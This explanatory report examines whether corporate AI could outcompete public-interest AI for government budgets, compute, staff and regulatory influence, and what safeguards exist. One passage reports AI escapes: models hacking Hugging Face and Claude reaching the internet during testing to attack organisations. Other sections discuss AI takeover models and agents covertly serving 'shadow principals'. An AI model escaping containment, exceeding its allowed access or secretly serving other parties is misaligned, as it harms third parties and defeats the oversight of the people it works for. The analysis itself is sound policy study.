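# Could corporate AI outcompete public-interest AI for resources and influence over government, and what safeguards have been proposed?

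## What corporate AI and public-interest AI compete for

Corporate AI is AI that private firms own and run to serve themselves or their paying customers. Public-interest AI serves the public, whoever built it. Both need money, computing power and skilled people, and governments write the rules for both. Some writers fear that corporate AI will usually win the competition for these resources and for influence over the rules, because a few companies own most of the machines behind advanced AI while public bodies mostly rent them. Others expect legal authority, competition or cheap models to protect public-interest AI, and some think government-controlled AI is the greater danger.

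Public AI is a narrower term, which its advocates use for AI that is publicly funded, open to public access and accountable to public institutions. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, lists three properties: the components are open for anyone to use and inspect, the system has a stated public purpose, and the public controls it through oversight, funding or direct production. These are matters of degree, and the essay describes six levels, from a commercial product with some public attributes to a system that is public in every part. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from a Harvard policy lab, uses a wider definition that also includes utility-style regulation of private AI companies, so a law could count as public AI even if no public body owned any computers.

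### Who owns a system and whom it serves

The most common arrangement is for a government office to use a commercial chatbot. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to US agencies until the end of 2028, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. OpenAI owns the model, but each agency decides how to use it. If an agency uses it to answer a veteran's question about a pension, the system is corporate AI by ownership and public-interest AI by use. A nonprofit can also build a tool for government staff on a company's model. Code for America (2026) is using Anthropic's Claude to build one that lets caseworkers look up federal, state and county rules on food benefits.

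Companies can build paid products on publicly funded open models if the licence allows. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre in Spain, is one of several institutions that have released such models for others to download and run on their own machines. To keep public value from ending up in private hands, *Public AI* proposes a principle of reciprocity, under which whoever benefits from public AI resources should accept the rules that govern them.

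A company's AI working inside a benefits system is the hardest case to classify. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* describes "Angelica", an AI agent from the startup Careforce. It telephones members of Kern Family Health Care, a Californian health plan, when they need to renew their coverage under Medi-Cal, the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes. The plan has spent about $370,000 on the software and estimates that having staff make the same 800,000-plus calls would have cost $2.4 million. Medi-Cal pays the plan for the people it enrols, so the plan gains when members stay covered. The members gain too, so the arrangement looks benign. But Mark Duggan, an economist at Stanford, warns that insurers could use such software to pick out the patients they want.

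In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, began a pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments may go ahead. Under the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, each company earns a share of the spending it averts. The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* points out that a company therefore earns more when it denies more requests. CMS monitors accuracy and, according to the digital-rights group EFF, requires a qualified clinician to review every denial, but EFF adds that AI recommendations often sway the people who check them.

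It is not yet clear whether the incentive does harm. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said that nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Private companies own the AI in both the Californian and the Medicare case. The cases differ in whose gain the contract rewards, which a register of owners would not show.

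### The layers of AI production

People in the field describe AI as a "stack" in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, in one long effort, and running it takes additional compute each time somebody uses it.

| Layer | What it consists of | Usual position of public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised processors, and the firms that design and make them | They lack this layer and depend on a few suppliers |
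| Data centres | Buildings full of chips, with the software that runs them | They rent most of what they use and own some research machines |
| Data | Text, images and records for training models or answering questions | They own large stores of records, though contractors often run the systems |
| Models | The trained systems themselves | They mostly pay for access to commercial models; some public centres release open ones |
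| Applications | Chatbots, case-handling tools, agents | They combine contractors' products with some in-house work |

*Public AI* concludes that most public projects will stay dependent on others for compute but face fewer obstacles in data and models. In *The Agentic State*, a white paper on AI agents in government, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) advise governments to rent compute, since a market for it already exists. They recommend that the state share the work of building common parts, such as identity and payment systems, and own outright only the layer that encodes law: the register of authorised agents, the audit trail, the means of appeal and the off switch. *Public AI* instead calls for publicly owned compute where necessary, along with open public models as near the frontier as possible. The disagreement is over whether a government that owns the off switch but rents everything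 below it is really in control, since it could switch off a bad service and still have no other supplier ready.

### What an AI agent is, and what it means for one to represent somebody

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. It can book an appointment and rebook it when the user's shift changes, as Angelica did for one office cleaner in Bakersfield, whereas a chatbot only tells the user how to book. Ilves and colleagues sort current agents into those that gather and analyse information, those that carry out tasks, and those that deal with people or other agents, sometimes by negotiating.

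An agent represents an organisation when the organisation has authorised it to act in its name and accepts the consequences. That authority needs limits that the other side can check. Ilves and colleagues propose giving each agent a signed digital credential that states whom it may act for, on which tasks and for how long. Whoever the agent acts for could revoke the credential at any time. Without something like this, a supplier that receives an offer from an agency's agent cannot know whether the offer binds anyone. Today's limits are mostly simpler. Angelica may arrange a renewal, but only county officials may decide who is eligible. The US tax agency uses agents from the software company Salesforce to process requests, and a Salesforce executive quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) says they will not pay out funds or make final decisions.

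Official counts combine agents with other kinds of AI, so they are better evidence of the trend in government use than of how many agents governments use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) says that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, including 1,818 that they had deployed or piloted. The 2025 total is 105 percent higher than the official total for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) uses a higher count for 2024 and puts the increase at 69 percent. Agencies report their own uses, and the Defense Department is exempt. In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* found 545 uses, twice as many as the previous survey.

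ExecutiveGov also reports a survey of US federal technology executives about AI agents specifically, in which 53 percent were exploring or piloting agents and 15 percent had deployed them. ServiceNow, which sells agents, sponsored the survey, so the numbers may be too high. Controls lag behind adoption. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that fewer than a third of federal agencies have a framework for overseeing agents, and fewer than a third have a written procedure for shutting one down.

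### Public budgets

AI companies competing for US federal money deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Since April 2025, its OneGov programme has tried to act as a single buyer for all agencies, which used to negotiate separately and often paid different prices for the same product, as FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* explains. The companies' opening prices were close to zero, with ChatGPT at $1 per agency and Google's Gemini at 47 cents for a year.

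Usage-based prices are now replacing those prices. From October 2026, agencies pay for ChatGPT by the token, a small piece of text, at half the usual rate. Anthropic offers Claude at 40 percent off, also by the token and with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Only Gemini keeps a price that doesn't depend on token use, until 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The GSA credits its AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings, but the director of its Office of IT Products said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* that prices will "eventually increase".

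Metering matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent working through dozens of steps uses many more tokens than a chatbot giving a single answer. US agencies also begin drafting their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, as Brookings notes. They must therefore guess how much AI they will use long before they know what it can do.

Chatbot subscriptions are a small part of the money at stake. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs awarded Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion to build AI into its existing work. States pay consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture to run the computer systems that decide who qualifies for health and food benefits. Changing these systems to comply with one federal law will cost five states at least $45.6 million, according to CBS News' *States pay Deloitte, others millions to comply with Trump law*. The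 same law gives states a reason to buy AI. Most states that make errors in at least 6 percent of food-benefit payments will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already bought tools that flag doubtful cases.

Companies also compete with the government's own staff to build its AI systems. Among US federal AI uses with a recorded developer, contractors were involved in 72 percent of those fully deployed, while those still in preparation are split about evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not scale them up. Most agencies' entries do not say who built the system, so the true share could be quite different.

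Ilves and colleagues expect this contest to widen. Governments now buy goods and services worth about $13 trillion a year, roughly a third of what they spend. If agents handled half of routine decisions and front-line work, and governments paid for them by results, more than half of government spending could be open to outside suppliers. This projection comes from enthusiasts, but the Medicare pilot shows what paying by results can look like.

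Direct bargaining between a company's agent and a public agency's agent is still mostly a prospect. Ilves and colleagues describe how it might work. Officials would set a maximum price, a tolerance for risk and a level of service, and their agent would then settle terms with the supplier's agent. The closest product available stops short of negotiating. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google released a preview of a platform whose agents compare suppliers' proposals with an agency's requirements and draft the paperwork for a decision. Google is also a government supplier, so agencies that use the tool will need to decide whether it may assess bids from Google or its rivals.

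### Compute, staff and energy

Public bodies compete with AI companies for chips and data-centre space, and both draw electricity from the same grids. Public bodies also rent computing capacity from cloud companies. Public programmes such as the European AI Factories buy some capacity for researchers, but *Public AI* argues that they should aim to reduce dependence rather than match commercial spending. This is in some tension with the hope expressed in the essay for public models near the frontier, because such models need a lot of compute.

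The competition for staff is easier to measure. Brookings counted more than 56,000 technical jobs that the US government has advertised since 2016, just over 1,600 of which mention AI. The yearly number of listings that mention AI rose to 318 in 2024. From the start of 2025 to spring 2026, the government posted just 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Government hiring is slow, pay is low by private standards, and agencies cannot simply raise their offers. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) contrasts private firms, which set wages and staff numbers freely, with agencies that work under standard pay scales, job protections and political oversight.

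Agents affect this competition mainly by using compute and by doing work that people would otherwise do. Kern's health plan estimates that Angelica does the calling work of 40 full-time employees. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, as summarised by Ilves and colleagues, expects computing power to replace human talent as the main limit on what an organisation can do. If he is right, agencies could worry less about salaries they cannot match, but would have to fund compute instead.

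### Influence over rules

Company executives and lobbyists meet legislators, regulators and purchasing officials, and each side puts pressure on the other. A government that buys AI can attach conditions to the purchase. Brookings describes a White House order that threatens to exclude models with "ideological biases" from federal contracts. It also describes a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in which the Pentagon called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given a US company. However, Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior AI adviser, told a forum in 2026 that government employees "can no longer have a mindset that you're competing with industry".

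AI agents already do some of the reading and analysis behind public rules. Virginia has used them to scan its regulations, and Boston's chief information officer uses an Anthropic agent to analyse city data and inform policy, PYMNTS reports. At the Food and Drug Administration, agents help staff review products before they reach the market. Officials still make the decisions in these cases, with help from software that often comes from the AI industry. An agent that argues a company's case directly to a regulator's agent is still only a future possibility. Ilves and colleagues imagine something similar, with government agents that adjust rules continuously and negotiate with markets in real time.

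## The argument that corporate AI will dominate

The case for expecting corporate AI to win has five premises:

1. Companies can field better AI agents than public bodies can, and more of them.
2. Agents will increasingly conduct the contests over budgets, compute and rules, or help people conduct them.
3. The side with better agents, or more of them, gets better terms.
4. Companies turn what they gain into more resources and friendlier rules, which pay for still better agents.
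5. Governments' legal authority and buying power do not make up for this.

Different authors hold different premises of this argument, and nobody seems to have argued for the whole of it. Most write about other contests, such as those between rich and poor users of AI or between people and the institutions that govern them, so their claims do not always apply to companies and public agencies.

In a hypothetical example, a city pays $4 million a year for its building-permit software, and the contract is about to expire. The supplier would still cover its costs at $2 million. Moving to a rival would cost the city the equivalent of $5 million a year, because it would have to transfer its records and retrain staff. The rival is the city's outside option, meaning what it can get without a deal. Any price between $2 million and $5 million leaves both sides better off than they would be without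 a deal. The $3 million difference is the surplus, the total gain that the two sides divide by bargaining.

### Who has the better agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how agents can differ. It defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents, or from differences in the agents' quality and number.

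Availability means whether somebody can use an agent at all. The agent has to be legal and on sale, the infrastructure to run it has to exist, and the user has to be able to afford it and know how to work it. Besides a model, a working agent needs software that connects the model to tools and keeps it on task, and only a few providers have good versions of that software. The city could buy the same chatbot as its supplier and still have nobody who can turn it into a negotiating agent.

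Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, use of tools and disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most, because intelligence limits how difficult a task an agent can handle, and tools determine whether it can act or only advise. An agent can catch up in one of these respects but not in others. Falling prices might give the city an agent as intelligent as the supplier's, while only the supplier's agent can look up what forty other cities pay. The best disposition depends on the job. Aggression can help an agent in a negotiation but hurt it in customer service.

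The number of agents matters because a larger group can try more approaches at once. Several weaker agents sometimes outperform a stronger one, particularly if they use different models or tools. But near-identical agents produce overlapping work, so the benefit of adding more can fall sharply. A company therefore gains less than one might expect from running a thousand copies of the same negotiator.

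Sharp and colleagues support the first premise only indirectly, because they do not compare companies with public agencies. They note that only a few large technology firms can afford to train the most capable models, that better models usually cost more per token, and that harder tasks use more tokens. Open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, remove the dependence on a provider but still require compute and engineers. All of these constraints would affect an agency with a fixed budget and few technical staff. However, a cheaper "good-enough" agent may suit most purposes. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses, and they stress that agents could also narrow existing gaps.

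A firm that sells permit software probably rents a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, just as the city does. Its advantage would therefore have to come from its data, engineers and willingness to spend. A frontier AI company bargaining for itself is in a stronger position because it could use a model it has not yet put on sale.

### When agents do the bargaining

Earlier technologies also favoured whoever could afford them, but Sharp and colleagues think agents are different because they are delegates rather than tools. A spreadsheet makes an analyst faster, but the analyst still chooses every step. An agent takes a goal and works out the steps itself, so someone who runs many agents is more like an employer who can add workers by buying more computing power. Agents can also compete with each other directly. Organisations that now send people to negotiate could let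 agents bid, plan and negotiate instead, at a speed no person can follow.

Several writers expect agents to handle many everyday dealings, and most of them welcome it. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British public research funder ARIA, describes agents that could faithfully represent people and "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" on their behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, treats agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact. Its title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining took little time or money. These works are mainly about markets and daily life. Extending the second premise to public budgets and regulation relies more on forecasts like those of Ilves and colleagues.

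The premise can hold even if AI handles only part of a negotiation. For example, a supplier's AI agent might read a city's budget and years of council minutes and work out that the city would pay up to $5 million. The city's agent might compare published prices but be unable to discover that the supplier's costs are only $2 million. People from each side might then meet and sign a contract for $4.6 million.

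The third premise would attribute the extra $600,000 a year to the better agent. Sharp and colleagues cautiously write that differences in agents' abilities could lead to worse outcomes for the weaker party, whether a consumer or another firm. Researchers have begun to test the idea in bargaining experiments. Even if it is right, a brilliant agent cannot get more than $5 million out of a city that knows what its alternative costs, so that alternative may matter more than the agent.

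The city also has to trust its own agent. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals" such as its developer, the platform it runs on or advertisers. If the company behind the city's agent also hosts the supplier's software, it earns money when the city renews. The city would struggle to tell whether its agent was bargaining as hard as it could.

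### Whether everyone having an agent would help

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that giving individual citizens good AI agents would be enough to protect them from those with stronger ones. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that even if everybody had a loyal AI representative, it would be strange if companies and states didn't have them too, since they are the ones paying for AI. Their representatives would probably also have far more compute.

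Companies already hire better lawyers than most people can. But people currently do a company's thinking, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. Kulveit thinks AI removes that chance, because a company can buy as much thinking as it wants. He would expect a cheap agent to lose to a lavishly funded corporate one, though he admits that this is "not clear" and that there is no theory of such contests. His research group tried to study the question by having AI systems bargain with each other, but it had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

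Kulveit's other argument would apply even if all agents were equally capable. A company can design its agents to share information and pursue one strategy. Citizens' agents serve people who want different things, so they may fail to act together even when doing so would benefit every citizen. Companies and states could then gain influence at citizens' expense, even if every citizen had a better tool than before. He still thinks representatives would help somewhat.

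The most ambitious reply is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. Krier argues that AI agents would remove the obstacle that keeps citizens from organising. Suppose a factory wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. At present, someone would have to find the residents, learn what each wants and get them to agree. The residents' agents could do this almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the pollution.

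Krier also addresses the problem of the resident who holds out for a fortune, using the similar case of a developer who wants to build in a neighbourhood. Each homeowner privately states the least they would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same clearing price. A homeowner who exaggerates risks losing the deal and gains nothing if it goes through. Governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents, and on questions of shared values each person's agent would carry equal weight regardless of wealth.

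This depends on who holds which rights at the start, as Krier acknowledges. If the law lets the factory pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, however easy it is to bargain. If the residents have a right to clean air, they may sell it cheaply because they need the money.

Others make more modest claims about coordination. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that near-term AI could help groups hold each other to account and find deals that benefit everybody. One reader of *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replied that AI representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators if they share values.

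Public bodies can meet that condition more easily than citizens can. Thirty cities that use the same permit software want much the same thing from its supplier, and their AI agents could bargain as a bloc. The US federal government already does something like this with human negotiators, through its OneGov programme. Kulveit's coordination argument therefore applies more strongly to individuals than to public bodies, and he never extended it to the latter.

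Another reader of the post wanted the government to run the whole system. Every citizen would get an equally powerful agent, and all the agents would debate in a parliament under fixed rules. This reader thought unregulated competition between agents would favour people who start out rich or let their agents act recklessly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a similar legislature, in which millions of AI proxies debate and vote. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* criticises stand-ins that developers build from a person's data or survey answers, because the person gets no further say in how the stand-in represents them. A government-run system would also give the government control over agents that citizens may need to use to oppose it.

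In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) proposes requiring AI developers to give outside firms enough access to adapt their models to different customers, without releasing the models to everyone. A city could then rent a model from one company and have another make it loyal to the city. That would reduce the problem of shadow principals, but the supplier could still outspend the city on compute.

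### How gains could compound

A third reader of Kulveit's post pointed out that many ways of making money require a lot of money to begin with. The richest people could therefore use AI advisers to pull further ahead, even if only individuals had them and all the advisers were equally intelligent.

Sharp and colleagues describe a similar loop for companies. A dominant firm uses its private data to build better agents, which improve its service and attract more users, who supply more data. In the city's case, every permit application gives the supplier more data to improve its system, and the extra $600,000 a year pays for engineers. The supplier might also write terms into the new contract that make it slower to export the city's records. If that raises the cost of leaving from $5 million to $6 million, the supplier can ask for more next time. Dependence on a supplier that would be costly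 or slow to replace is called vendor lock-in.

The fourth premise also applies to politics, since the supplier could spend part of its gain on lobbying for technical standards that its own product already meets. Sharp and colleagues worry that wealthy actors could use large numbers of agents to flood public consultations or run influence campaigns, although agents could also help small campaign groups draft proposals. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a fuller version of this loop, in which those with economic power fund political campaigns and control media, and political decisions determine which industries stay profitable.

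AI agents could also help the incumbent's rivals. Sharp and colleagues note that cheap, widely available agents could let start-ups do work that used to require many employees. A rival's agents might convert the city's records in a week and cut the city's switching cost to $3 million. The present supplier could then no longer charge $4.6 million, however good its negotiator was.

### Why public authority might not be enough

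Unlike an ordinary customer, a city can hold an open competition and ask the state legislature to make suppliers hand over records in a usable form. National governments can go further, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kulveit puts his hope in this kind of authority, concluding that people need "something like a state" that is committed to empowering its citizens. He therefore cannot be counted as a supporter of the fifth premise, although he has also helped explain why a state might lose that commitment.

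Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover. People exert some of that influence explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the rest comes from being needed. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, and it depends on officials and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work and taxes come from AI profits, that incentive and that dependence weaken even though elections continue. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another, because economic power shapes politics and culture.

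*The Intelligence Curse* argues that once capital and control over AI matter far more than human labour, powerful actors have reasons to break the social contract. It treats this outcome as avoidable and calls for keeping people economically relevant and strengthening democratic institutions.

These arguments concern people and institutions and do not imply that companies will beat governments. Kulveit and colleagues count the state among the institutions that could stop serving people. Their argument supports the fifth premise in a different way, because a government could have all the authority it needs but no longer have much reason to use it for the public.

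*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that it is hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned (pursuing goals their owners did not intend). It argues that the danger is power collecting in those leaders' hands, which is closer to the fear about corporate AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still depended on people for much of its work, governments would continue to need people too.

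Sharp and colleagues add more familiar reasons for doubt. Technology may change much faster than institutions can adapt, which entrenches inequalities in who can deploy agents. They think this is especially likely where there is also a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the bodies meant to regulate it. A government that tried to guarantee everyone an agent through one provider could also create the lock-in it wanted to avoid.

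Two mathematical models describe how officials could keep their formal authority but lose the ability to use it. The more careful one, from the research institute RAND, is in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026). It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a decision if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

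In a purchasing committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members are enough to make a decision, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI systems replace two of the people, each group still includes at least one person, but only one group consists entirely of people. If a third AI system replaces another person, the three systems can decide everything without the two remaining people, even though the voting rule hasn't changed.

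Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. People can lose control by leaving the group that decides, by sharing it with AI systems, or through agenda control, in which AI chooses the options they vote on. The formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, leaving everyone else without influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why this might be permanent: the AI systems might not give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems would be expensive. He suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide.

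Sahoo comes closest to holding the fifth premise. Sahoo describes a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In this future, governments respond to vivid crises and neglect slow problems, and the experts who could prevent disasters leave or move to emergency work. Meanwhile, AI systems keep allocating resources according to the values that prevailed when officials set them up. Rules that let people contest AI decisions don't help much, because people need expertise to use them.

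The model follows an institution's capacity, C, to contest and change AI recommendations:

C in the next year = C × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. U equals 1 if staff leave their capacity unused that year and 0 if they use it. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything and never exercises its own judgement loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year and half its initial capacity in under four years. In the baseline case, capacity passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions, combined with rules that reserve attention for important problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. With other values for the two rates, the baseline case reaches that point after as few as 8 years or as many as 50.

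These dates deserve little weight. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise, and the finding that safeguards only delay the collapse depends heavily on that choice. The evidence is also poor. One source for the rate of loss from disuse is a psychology article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. In a historical test, Sahoo puts US federal spending on prevention at $150 billion in 2007 and calls this about 86 percent of all federal spending, but the total that year was around $2.7 trillion. The underlying worry is still reasonable, since an organisation that stops making a kind of decision tends to lose the people who know how to make it.

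By the third renewal of its permit software contract, the city might have no specialist in that software. An AI agent compares suppliers and gives the council three choices to vote on. The council keeps all its legal powers, but nobody on the staff would notice if a cheaper fourth choice were missing. If the supplier or one of its business partners controls the agent, the result is the corporate dominance that the five premises predict. If the city owns the agent, the council has still lost much of its control, but no company has necessarily gained it.

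## The arguments that it will not, or that government AI is the greater danger

The argument for corporate dominance depends on all five of its premises, so an opponent only has to refute one. Some opponents say that governments have powers no company can match. Others expect institutions to slow AI's effects enough for public bodies to catch up, or expect good agents to become so common that companies lose their advantage. Still others worry more about government control of AI than about companies winning. Most of these writers were addressing other questions, such as how to make AI safe, not contests between companies and public agencies.

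### Governments can compel, fine and exclude companies

A government can tax a company, fine it, refuse it a licence or shut it out of public contracts, while a company can refuse to sell to a government but has no equivalent powers over it. People who stress this imbalance reject the fifth premise because they think governments' legal authority and buying power do make up for companies' advantages.

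The European Union has some of the strongest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the Commission's AI Office can escalate a case. It can first demand documents, such as test reports and summaries of training data. If those leave doubts, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

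A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. Ignoring a request for documents can bring a fine of 1 percent of turnover. If a company promises changes, the European Commission may make those promises legally binding instead of pursuing the case. The Commission calls informal talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks fail.

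The first test of these powers began after several AI escapes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. By December it was planning formal investigations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The courts may have to decide whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models that are already on the market, but a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says it applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

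The United States has acted more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export-control powers against a particular frontier model. A government can evidently take a company's best product off the market within hours. But any public agency that relied on those models would have lost them too, and the order did not provide a replacement.

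Governments also have reasons to leave such powers unused. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, reject the common picture of states and AI companies as natural enemies. They define power as the ability of one side to influence, constrain or enable the other, and they sort dealings between the two into four kinds:

| Relationship | Examples of how it works | Case study |
|---|---|---|
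| Companies weaken states | Threatening to relocate, lobbying, keeping details of models secret | Foreign political manipulation on Meta's platforms |
| States weaken companies | Fines, breaking up monopolies, compulsory safety tests, cutting off electricity or computing | The EU's digital laws |
| Companies strengthen states | Surveillance tools, weapons, economic growth, better public services | DeepSeek in China |
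| States strengthen companies | Subsidies, loopholes, protection from antitrust law, priority access to chips | US deregulation and support for the Stargate data-centre project |

The framework lists the means each side has but, as Singh and Reuel acknowledge, does not measure power, so it cannot show whether states or companies are gaining overall. It also leaves out how each side responds to the other. Its main lesson for this debate is that a government may want its companies to be strong. The US administration that switched off Anthropic's models has also repealed safety rules and championed Stargate, a venture by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so a European fine on one of them could start a dispute between governments.

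Regulators also need enough staff to use their powers. Christoph describes the AI Office as badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in them in the first year. Christoph thinks the cases still made platforms take the rules more seriously.

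Even vigorous enforcement of the AI Act would address only part of the problem, because the Commission's new powers concern the safety and transparency of models. They would not stop the supplier in the permit-software example from charging the city $4.6 million a year. To prevent that, the city would need competition law, purchasing rules or a rival supplier.

### Institutions change more slowly than AI does

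In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will limit how fast society changes. If they are right, the second premise, that agents will increasingly conduct contests over budgets and rules, may take a long time to come true.

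Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. "Normal" puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without being superintelligent. Before a new ability has much economic effect, somebody has to build a product around it, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve it. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want the trials to change, and they criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle.

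Public purchasing has many such obstacles. A supplier's AI agent might negotiate a contract in seconds, but a city may still have to publish a notice, wait for bids and hold a council vote. The supplier's speed would then give it little advantage, and the city would have months to check the offer.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Setting a budget or designing a benefits policy is open-ended too, so progress on mathematics or coding may be a poor guide to how soon agents will take over such work.

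Cheaper models strengthen the case that corporate AI will not outcompete public-interest AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, an agent that now costs a supplier $1 million a year to run would cost a city $100,000 a year after one year and $10,000 a year after two. The supplier would have a better agent by then, but if the older one is good enough to check a contract or search for rival suppliers, the first premise, that companies can field better agents, matters much less. Open-weight models would weaken that premise further.

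Slow adoption could just as easily widen the gap, because some organisations adopt more slowly than others. Ball writes that government agencies tend to adopt technology later than private firms, for cultural, bureaucratic and legal reasons. He gives the example of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have bipartisan support in Congress, yet the bureau is short of money and uses outdated computer systems. If a supplier takes two years to reorganise around AI agents and a city takes six, the city will spend four years at a disadvantage, however cheap the agents are.

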